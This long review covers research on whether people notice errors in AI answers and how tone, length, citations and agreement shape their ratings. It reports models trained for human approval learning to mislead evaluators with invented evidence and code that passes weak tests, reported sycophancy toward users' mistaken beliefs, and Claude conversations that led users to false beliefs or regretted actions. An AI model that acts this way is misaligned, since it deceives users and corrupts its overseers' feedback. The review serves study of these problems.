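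Even physicians miss medical errors in AI-written text. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers looked at whether the physicians removed them before sending the replies, as PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains. According to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to address the errors adequately, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

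Training in AI doesn't seem to solve this. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could choose to consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's suggestions, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial's preprint, adds that the physicians came from several institutions in Pakistan. The trial measured diagnostic reasoning rather than how often physicians noticed the errors, but the lower scores make it very unlikely that everyone spotted them.

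A trial of AMIE, a medical model from Google, is more reassuring. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses, and *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that cardiologists who oversee the model usually catch them. In one case, they noticed that AMIE had described a feature of the heart that the scan report didn't explicitly mention. But because the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, it leaves out any errors they missed.

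### Training for approval can hide errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model for human approval makes its errors harder to notice, whereas the experiments above took the AI's answers as given. For each task, people judged the model's answers to the same 250 questions before and after reinforcement learning.

In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments and another with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests. In training, the model was rewarded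 automatically when its program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students usually checked code.

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the noticing rate fell sharply:

| Task and source of reward | Noticing rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
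| Reading, judgements of arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 53% | 30% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 70% | 52% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. The difference came from the model's output. Before training, its arguments would sometimes start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, which revealed the error. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read, and some of the faulty ones passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often.

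In *Confirmation bias* (2025), many of the people who successfully judged a model's claims did so by asking targeted questions until the model contradicted itself. This is one of the better ways for a non-expert to catch an error, but it would probably fail with a model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

A later replication attempt by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on how far the result of Wen and colleagues generalises. It found that the training code for the reading task cut the passages off so early that about 87% no longer contained enough information for the model to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could only reward answers for sounding right. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

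Chandna and colleagues repaired the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could handle long texts, and let it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning must also have made some difference.

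In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team said that cutting off long texts is common in practice. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. Their paper didn't mention this, and the critics seem right that the experiment is weak evidence about well-run training with professional raters.

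The reply is more persuasive about ordinary users, who often have no source to check against and rate an answer on how it sounds. Chandna and colleagues draw the same distinction and accept that training on user feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people. But a deployed model is usually much more likely to be right than the model in the original experiment was, so accuracy can still be rewarded where users can check.

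Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study with the repaired model, so it isn't known whether people would have found its remaining errors easier or harder to notice. They could be harder to notice, because a model can become more convincing when it is wrong even as it becomes more accurate.

The noticing rate can fall even without training for approval, because developers fix the obvious errors first. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, half subtle and half blatant, and users notice them at the rates that Nahar and colleagues measured. Users notice about 41. If the developer removes all the blatant errors, users notice about 14 of the remaining 50. The number of errors has halved, but the number that users could complain about has fallen by about 65%, so a developer who tracked complaints would overestimate the improvement.

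### What paid participants can show about users

These noticing rates are hard to compare across subjects and levels of expertise because no two of the studies used the same errors. Laypeople rejected wrong medical advice in 58% of their responses, while only a quarter to a third of physicians properly dealt with an error in a draft. This gap doesn't show that laypeople know more medicine, because the laypeople had to judge whether each piece of advice was accurate, while the physicians were working through an inbox. Someone using an assistant to finish a piece of work is in a situation closer to the physicians'.

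The subject also affects how easily people can check for errors. The students who checked programs could run them, and before training they noticed more errors than the readers did. A user can test code in seconds but usually has no quick way to check a date or a drug dose.

Most of the experiments probably encouraged people to look for errors more than they would in ordinary use. Researchers usually asked participants explicitly about accuracy, and wrong answers were common. Two-thirds of the answers were wrong in the study by Nahar and colleagues, and a third were wrong in the study by Denecke and Gabarron. Users of a good assistant see far fewer errors and have less reason to watch for them.

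Other differences make ordinary users more likely than study participants to notice errors. Paid participants don't choose the questions, and they lose nothing by believing a wrong answer. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no decision to make, and so had less reason to engage with the answers. Someone asking about their own plant might know that watering it every day nearly killed it last time. Users can also look things up, which Steyvers and colleagues told participants in their trivia experiment not to do. But a financial stake doesn't guarantee good judgement. Wen and colleagues paid readers twice as much for a correct judgement as for an incorrect one, and after training those readers still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

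Experiments like these are best at comparing conditions, such as subtle and blatant errors or answers with and without a warning, because the researchers control what people see. They can't measure how often a developer's own users notice errors, because those users bring their own questions and may discover an error days later, when a plant wilts or a program crashes. By then they are usually no longer thinking about rating the answer. The large drop in trust after Warren and colleagues revealed the errors suggests that these later ratings would reflect accuracy much better than ratings given straight after reading.

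## Experiments on how tone, length and agreement move ratings

An answer's rating can also depend on how confident it sounds, how long it is, how many sources it cites and whether it agrees with the user. To study these influences, some researchers produce answers in different styles and compare their ratings. Others use large collections of existing votes to estimate how much each feature of an answer contributed. The first method is better for determining whether a feature caused a difference in ratings, while the second covers what people choose when they ask their own questions.

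### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and a third set of answers had no such instruction. Crowdworkers then marked the answers that contained factual errors, with advice to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals to answer, the two groups arrived at very different error rates:

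| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' ranking of the answers by accuracy was the reverse of the researchers'. The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found the most errors in them. For every 100 assertive answers that the researchers would have marked as wrong, the crowdworkers marked about 9, compared with about 57 for cautious answers.

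The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the true error rates of the three tones may not differ much. But the gap between the two groups on assertive answers is far too large to be chance. It probably overstates how often individual people miss errors, because the method took the majority of several crowdworkers' marks, which may have hidden errors that only one person caught. Complicated language didn't have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported about as many errors in answers full of technical terms as in answers written for a child.

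Assertive answers also got higher ratings for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect), though this could be partly because good answers sound more assertive. The cautious instruction produced the lowest-rated answers, even though they contained the fewest errors. Some of the low ratings were deserved. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and one model, asked how to make sloe gin, said it didn't know much about that and described how to make regular gin instead.

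An answer can sound confident because it is emphatic or because it has no hedges, and the hedges seem to matter more to ratings. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined human choices between pairs of answers in existing training data and found that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. They did not favor emphasis, since emphatic phrases appeared slightly more often in the rejected answers (2.95%) than in the chosen ones (2.72%). A reward model showed the same pattern more strongly, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Training a model on such scores would strongly discourage it from expressing doubt but do little to encourage emphasis.

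### "I don't know" against a guess

Ratings reward guessing if a guess earns more approval on average than an honest "I don't know". Nahar and colleagues recorded 71% likes for correct answers and 52% for answers with subtle errors. At those rates, a guess with an even chance of being right would get about 61.5% likes if its errors were subtle. "I don't know" would need likes from more than 52% of users to beat even a guess that was certain to be subtly wrong.

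The evidence on refusals suggests that this would be difficult. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten kinds of fault and a different group rate the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other fault, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. Raters also agreed with each other much more about refusals than about factual errors, which take more work to spot.

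Still, a flat "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" annoys users more than an "I don't know" with a suggestion of where to look. A well-written "I don't know" therefore probably lowers ratings no more than a refusal does.

Reward models also score confident errors higher than hedged ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared direct answers with otherwise identical versions that added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Every reward model tested gave wrong answers a higher score without the hedge. Adjusting the models partly corrected this bias. They then scored direct answers higher on questions where they had originally ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where they had ranked them incorrectly. This is only indirect evidence about people, since a reward model can exaggerate the preferences it learns from.

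A well-placed hedge is useful to the reader. In the experiment on human–AI teamwork in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the AI messages that were wrong. People's acceptance of these messages fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct messages hardly changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 hedges landed on correct messages. Acceptance of wrong messages then fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

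That experiment measured whether people accepted a message, not how they rated it. Someone who sensibly ignores a doubtful answer may still click thumbs-down because they didn't get the information they wanted. The developer would then record a failure even though the hedge had helped the user avoid relying on a doubtful answer.

### Length and formatting

The best-known attempt to separate style from quality comes from Arena, the current name of Chatbot Arena. The site turns its users' votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for turning the results of contests into strengths:

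log odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B

Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so zero means an even chance. The calculation finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. These strengths reflect everything that wins votes, so a model can climb the ranking by writing longer answers.

In August 2024, the site's operators introduced an adjustment called style control, announced in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, it adds the difference in style between the two answers to the equation:

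log odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + *w* × style difference

The calculation now estimates *w*, the weight of style, along with the strengths. The actual version gives separate weights to differences in length, number of headings, number of bold passages and number of lists. The difference in length is divided by the two answers' combined length, so twenty extra words have a large effect if they make one answer twice as long as the other, but very little if both answers are long.

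Suppose that model A beats model B 60% of the time, and that its answers always have a style lead of one unit. If *w* is 0.3, style accounts for 0.3 of A's log odds of 0.41. The remaining 0.11 means that A would win only about 53% of the time against B if their styles were the same. (These numbers are invented.)

After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two smaller models that had ranked surprisingly high, dropped below most of the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place on difficult prompts. Length had the largest effect, and formatting mattered much less.

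Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also includes style control in the method for a competing leaderboard. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and they extended Arena's adjustment to cover emojis and the sentiment of an answer.

A style-adjusted score still measures preference, not accuracy. It retains the effect of any influence left out of the equation, including errors that voters don't notice. The adjustment can also remove too much. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that reasons step by step, which makes it both longer and better, so penalising its length also penalises its reasoning. Hosking and colleagues likewise found that raters preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem, which suggests that they weren't simply rewarding length.

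### Citations

Sources should help users judge accuracy, because users can check claims against them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people use sources this way. They collected more than 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from models that could search the web, then applied the same kind of regression as Arena.

Voters again preferred longer answers, with a weight of 0.334. An answer one unit longer on the researchers' length scale would beat an otherwise equally strong answer about 58% of the time. For questions that asked for a simple fact, the weight was only 0.156, or about a 54% chance of winning. Voters also preferred answers with more citations, with a weight of 0.209, or about a 55% chance of winning.

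The researchers then used a language model to check, in roughly 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Voters rewarded irrelevant citations (weight 0.27) almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. A claim that its cited source doesn't support is a factual error as defined earlier, even if the claim is true, so adding errors of this kind through irrelevant citations was associated with more votes.

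These are correlations, and answers with many citations may also be more thorough. Some preferences that look careless may be sensible. For example, voters liked answers that cited Wikipedia slightly less than those that cited technical forums, blogs or social media. Miroyan and colleagues looked at the rejected answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about recent news.

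In a more encouraging part of the study, the researchers entered one Google model in Arena's ordinary chat section with and without web search, and hid the citations. Voters had no clear preference overall, but on simple factual questions they reliably preferred the version with search. Since they couldn't see the citations, they must have been responding to the answers themselves.

They may have been responding to specific dates, names and figures, which the researchers say are typical of answers based on a search. Such details are a reasonable sign of accuracy when they come from a real search, but a much worse one when the model made them up.

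### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had used to train models. Human raters had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as how truthful, empathetic or assertive they were, and the researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices.

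Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. These raters also favored truthful answers, but when the user is wrong, an answer can't be truthful and still agree with the user.

Sharma and colleagues tested that situation with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a correction that explained why the misconception was wrong and a persuasive argument for it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The researchers made the task harder by picking each false answer as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts and not letting people look anything up. But the crowdworkers were judging someone else's misconception,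 and a user who held the belief might have found the correction less welcome.

The way an answer corrected the user strongly affected its score from the reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human choices. The model scored a persuasive false answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Adding an explanation, which gives the reader a reason to believe the correction, therefore helped the accurate answer.

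A newer and larger analysis suggests that raters favor agreement less strongly than people often assume. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored how much answers agreed with users' claims in three datasets of human preferences. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena votes and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries.

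Much of this agreement was appropriate. In the Chatbot Arena votes, the gap was 14.2 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and 7.8 points when the claim was contested, so voters favoured agreement more when it was warranted. They did much worse on moral and interpersonal questions, where the gap was 23.4 points when the user's claim was invalid. In Community Alignment, the corresponding gap was slightly negative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of raters explain some of the difference. A developer can therefore change how strongly ratings favour agreement by changing the raters or their instructions.

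Experiments on personal advice show a clearer preference for agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported two such experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and added a third in a 2026 article of the same title, for a total of 2,405 participants. In one, people imagined being in a dispute in which members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that sided either with them or with the forum. In another, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

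Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of the approving replies 9% to 15% higher, a difference of 0.46 to 0.90 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers also varied whether a reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. This change in tone had no reliable effect on quality ratings, which suggests that participants were rewarding the approval and not just a friendly tone.

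However, the study had no neutral reply for comparison. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants had probably behaved reasonably, and they were right to rate that chatbot lower. Moral judgements are also harder to check than dates or doses, so the results may not carry over to factual questions.

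Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to testing accuracy. They gave the same OpenAI model different sets of instructions. One version, called "objective", was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. On a test of common misconceptions, in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, this version finished with 81.9% correct answers, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions. A version told to put agreement ahead of accuracy finished with 8.7%.

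The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The objective version got an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the ordinary model. People also found the objective version less respectful and trusted it less. The sycophantic versions didn't do significantly better than the ordinary model.

These results don't show that people preferred wrong answers, because the participants never saw the misconception test and the policy questions had no correct answer. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the model expressed it. An equally firm but more tactful version might have closed much of the gap.

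People can notice flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that participants asked specifically about sycophancy scored the more sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations higher on it. But participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described approving and disapproving chatbots as objective about equally often. Specific questions may draw out judgments that people leave out of a general rating. The same seems to be true of errors. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, people who had just checked an answer for specific faults gave overall scores that reflected those faults more closely.

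### Comparing manner with the error penalty

The studies use different scales, but they can be roughly compared by converting the likes from Nahar and colleagues into votes between two answers. If a voter picks the answer they would have liked, and flips a coin if they would have liked both or neither, a correct answer would beat one with a subtle error about 60% of the time and one with a blatant error about 69% of the time.

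In the Search Arena votes, a response with a one-unit lead in length wins about 58% of the time, and one with a one-unit lead in citations wins about 55%. In the Anthropic data, a response that agrees with the user wins at most about 56% of the time. None of these advantages alone would quite make up for a subtle error. Length and citations together would, since adding their weights gives about 63%, but they wouldn't make up for a blatant error. On simple factual questions, where length matters less, the two would roughly cancel out a subtle error.

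This calculation probably makes voters seem more reliable than they are, because participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues soon knew that it was about accuracy. When people barely notice an error, the manner of an answer can easily affect its rating more than the error does. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, wrong answers were rated only 0.15 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale. Naveed and Fain's objective assistant scored 0.64 points lower for satisfaction, also on a five-point scale, though satisfaction is not the same as perceived accuracy.

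Confident wording is more worrying than extra length or flattery because it can shrink the average penalty for an error by making raters less likely to notice it, whereas length and flattery have to outweigh the penalty. In the earlier invented example, a noticed error lowered approval by 65 points. If the ratios from Hosking and colleagues were true noticing rates, the average penalty for an error would be about 37 points in a cautious answer, 14 in an ordinary one and 6 in an assertive one.

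## Who gives feedback and who does not

Users of AI products rarely rate an answer unless asked. In published figures for products in everyday use, the share of answers rated ranges from about 0.1% to 6%. Most of these figures come from specialised tools rather than the best-known assistants.

### How few answers get a rating

The lowest published rate comes from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can hold a finger on a message and add a heart, but only about 0.1% of messages got one, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. (Meta AI also has thumbs, so the overall rate would be higher.)

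*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 regular users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant for Google's own programmers. In spring 2025, these programmers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The ratings came from only about 120 conversations, so at least two-thirds of the programmers rated nothing. However, an automatic classifier found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of the turns, mostly negative.

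Users of Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, rated fewer than 2% of its reports between February and August 2025, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026).

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot at a Brussels hospital in which 28 physicians had access to an assistant. They rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%) and labelled three as factual errors or hallucinations. These physicians were volunteers, and feedback fell after the hospital opened the assistant to other staff in May 2025.

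The other tool is jAImes, a free German chatbot about Parkinson's disease. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) counted 337 ratings on 6,146 answers (about 5.5%) between November 2025 and March 2026. Two unusually long conversations produced 12 of the 38 negative ratings, which shows how much a couple of users can affect the results when few people rate answers.

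Feedback rates are far higher in organised studies. Participants rated 42.5% of answers in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, which tested chatbots for rheumatology patients. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), researchers asked 11 people to give feedback on every analysis they finished and received 96 submissions from 111 conversations.

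Surveys can also overstate how often users give feedback. In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed ChatGPT users, and 76% said they had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. Just over half of those said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. No published log of everyday use shows a rate close to that. The survey sample probably contains far more active raters than a typical group of users, because Cooper and Zafiroglu were looking for people who had sent feedback and recruited partly on forums for AI enthusiasts.

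The share of answers that get a vote doesn't show how many users vote. If 1% of answers get a vote, every user might be voting on one answer in a hundred, or 2% of users might be voting on half of their answers while everyone else never votes. In the second case, the company learns almost nothing from the votes about the other 98% of its users.

### Why people stay silent

Some people don't know that they can give feedback. In the ChatGPT survey, 78 people gave their main reason for never sending feedback. Of these, 27 didn't know about the option and 7 weren't sure how to use it. Another 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need for it. Only one was dissatisfied but thought feedback wouldn't lead to improvements.

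Beginners may be especially unlikely to give feedback. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users about how they respond when a conversation goes wrong. Five of them, including schoolteachers and retired people, had little experience using chatbots for complex tasks. These five typically said that they hadn't known feedback was possible or that ChatGPT had never asked for it.

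The eleven experienced users, who came from technology companies and universities, knew how to object but often didn't bother. Instead, they repeated the request, started a new chat or switched to another model. Several accepted a flawed answer and fixed it themselves because that was faster. A user who fixes an answer has noticed the error and may well know the right answer, so their report would be unusually valuable, but the company sees only that the conversation ended.

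Explaining an error also takes effort, and several interviewees found it hard to say why an answer was wrong. Some skipped careful checking when they were short of time. Griot and colleagues suspect that busy physicians had little reason to make extra clicks for an answer that was just good enough.

Product design can add to the problem. Frik and colleagues found feedback buttons that appeared only when the user hovered over an answer or pressed and held it. Some products accepted feedback on their websites but not in their mobile versions, which would exclude people who only use a phone. The forms often lacked an explanation of how users would benefit from giving feedback, and some of the eBay customers doubted that anyone would read their reports or fix the problem. That doubt is understandable, since only 17 of the 152 people in the ChatGPT survey who had sent written comments had heard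 back.

Better design seems to help. When Sharma, Zhang and colleagues added features to a chatbot to make feedback easier, 20 participants gave more and better feedback than they did with ordinary ChatGPT. But asking people for ratings changes who responds. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) points out that a request will persuade some users and annoy others, so neither a button nor a request produces a representative sample.

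Whether people give feedback also depends on the answer they get. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that rated Claude conversations may overrepresent those that went notably well or badly. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and save it for the concrete answer at the end.

### Users, voters and votes

Ratings can misrepresent the public because some groups use a product more, because some groups of users rate answers more often, or because groups judge the same answer differently. These causes need different remedies.

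Who uses a product depends heavily on its purpose and how new it is. Surveys in spring 2023 found that only about 15% of American adults had tried ChatGPT. More than three-quarters of the users in Cooper and Zafiroglu's sample were under 35, and 63% were men. By contrast, 46% of the jAImes conversations in which users gave their age came from people in their sixties, and 25% from people in their seventies.

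Among ChatGPT users, Cooper and Zafiroglu found little sign that age or sex affected what kinds of feedback people gave. Their sample therefore probably had more men because of who used ChatGPT or answered the survey, not because men were more willing to rate responses. Experience had a clearer effect. Daily users were more likely to have used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had worked with AI tools before were more likely to have written comments. Written comments also varied by region. None of these relationships was strong. The survey also reveals little about differences between language groups, because its paid participants had to be fluent in English.

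Users who are familiar with AI do not necessarily know the subject of the answers they rate. A programmer who rates answers every day may be no better than anyone else at spotting a wrong drug dose.

The best-known evidence on how different groups judge answers is PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 models. They included samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, participants wrote their own opening questions and scored up to four answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

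PRISM largely removes differences in who chooses to rate, because rating was part of the task. Groups still ranked the models differently, and the average scores hid the preferences of minority groups. But people asked different questions, so some of the disagreement could have arisen because a model was better at answering one group's questions. The participants were more diverse than the raters in some earlier datasets, but they still leaned young, white and educated.

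For factual errors, the most important difference between groups may be in what they notice. Polish users are more likely than most to spot a wrong date in Polish history. If few of them send reports, more reports from Americans won't make up for the missing ones.

Cooper and Zafiroglu noted in 2024 that the number and characteristics of people who had sent feedback on ChatGPT were not public. There still seem to be no public breakdowns of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini ratings by users' age, sex, country, language or expertise.

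Studies of older rating systems can fill part of this gap. An AI company could copy the Yahoo radio study by asking a random group of users to rate random answers and comparing their ratings with those from volunteers. But neither that study nor the one of eBay auctions shows which groups of AI users vote. eBay buyers also left feedback on most auctions, and when only 1% of answers get a rating, the raters could be much less typical of all users.

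### When one language group reports more

Differences in reporting affect repairs. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers each in English, Polish and Swahili, and 5% are wrong in every language. Suppose also that English speakers correctly report 0.4% of the wrong answers, Polish speakers 0.1% and Swahili speakers 0.004%.

Suppose also that the errors in each language come from 100 recurring mistakes, such as a wrong date for a public holiday, and that each mistake reaches 500 people. The company fixes any mistake with a score of at least three. At first, each report counts as one point. The company then reweights the reports to make up for the different reporting rates, so that a Polish report counts as four points and a Swahili report as 100. If people report independently, the expected results are:

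| Language | Wrong answers | Correct reports | Mistakes fixed, equal weights | Mistakes fixed, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50,000 | 200 | 32 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| Polish | 50,000 | 50 | 1 of 100 | 39 of 100 |
| Swahili | 50,000 | 2 | 0 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

With equal weights, English speakers report mistakes four times as often as Polish speakers but get over twenty times as many repairs. Fixing the most-reported mistakes first turns the difference in reporting into a larger difference in repairs. A mistake needs three reports to qualify for repair, and English mistakes average two reports while Polish mistakes average 0.5.

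Reweighting works well for Polish speakers, because a single report from them is now enough to get a mistake fixed. But counting a report four times doesn't make it more likely to be right. The company should use the weights to choose which reports to investigate, then check the facts before changing anything.

Giving Swahili reports more weight barely helps Swahili speakers, because 98 of the 100 mistakes in Swahili get no reports to weight. The few reports that do arrive have far too much influence, since one mistaken click in Swahili would count as much as 25 Polish reports.

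Survey researchers have a standard formula for how much information unequal weights cost when they estimate an average:

effective number of reports = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The 250 weighted English and Polish reports give about as much information as 160 equally weighted ones, which is a tolerable loss. Adding the two Swahili reports, each with a weight of 100, cuts that effective number to about 17.

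The same approach can correct an approval rate. If 90% of English votes and 70% of Polish votes are positive, and English speakers cast 80% of the votes, the raw average is 86%. If the two languages have equal traffic, weighting them equally gives 80%. This assumes that Polish speakers who vote are similar to those who don't. If the Polish speakers who vote are mostly daily users with a background in AI, giving their votes more weight increases their influence but doesn't add the views of beginners.

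A company can also reweight only by characteristics it knows. Language is usually obvious from the conversation, but jAImes users gave their age in 11% of conversations and their role, such as patient or relative, in 14%.

A company also cannot work out how to weight reports from different languages using the reports alone, because fewer reports in Polish could mean fewer errors. It could find out by auditing a sample of answers in each language. For Swahili, checking 1,000 random answers would also find about 25 times as many errors as users correctly reported from a million answers, although the company would need checkers who can read Swahili.

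## What rating logs from deployed assistants show

In logs of real use, people ask their own questions and rate answers for their own reasons. But unlike in experiments with planted errors, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. Researchers usually have a language model label the conversations, then compare its labels with the users' reactions. The results depend heavily on what the labels mean and how well the model applies them.

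### False beliefs and thumbs-up on Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two outside colleagues, is the study that comes closest to comparing thumbs ratings with false beliefs. It examines "disempowerment", in which an assistant leads people to inaccurate beliefs, to moral judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. The researchers took 563,612 conversations that Claude users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, in nearly equal numbers for every month except the last. Users had given 79.8% of them a thumbs-up.

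Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations barely relevant to the subject, such as coding help, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the rest. Some labels, called "potential", described a risk of distortion. For beliefs, the risk was rated moderate if, for example, Claude validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. Other labels, called "actualized", required explicit evidence in the conversation that the distortion had happened.

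| Label | Evidence required | Approval compared with 79.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential (beliefs, values or actions) | The exchange could distort what the user believes, values or does | Higher for all three |
| Actualized, beliefs | The user clearly adopts or acts on a false or unfounded belief | Higher |
| Actualized, values | The user takes a moral view from Claude and later regrets it | Substantially lower |
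| Actualized, actions | The user acts on Claude's guidance and regrets it | Substantially lower |

The paper shows the approval rates for these groups only in a chart without exact figures. It describes typical cases from a separate random sample of conversations. Some users who adopted false beliefs thanked Claude for opening their eyes, then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracies that didn't exist. Users who regretted their actions had often sent a romantic interest or relative a message that Claude drafted, and some came back and told Claude "it wasn't me".

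A good part of this pattern comes from how the groups were defined, so it is weak evidence that people reward falsehoods until they get hurt. The two groups with low approval contain only people who expressed regret, and someone who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" isn't likely to click thumbs-up. Users usually got the false-belief label by expressing strong conviction, and a user who writes "I'm convinced now" probably likes the conversation whether or not the belief is true. The 79.8% baseline includes conversations with broken programs and misunderstood requests, which probably lower it. A fairer comparison would be with users who had become equally convinced of something true, but the study has no such group.

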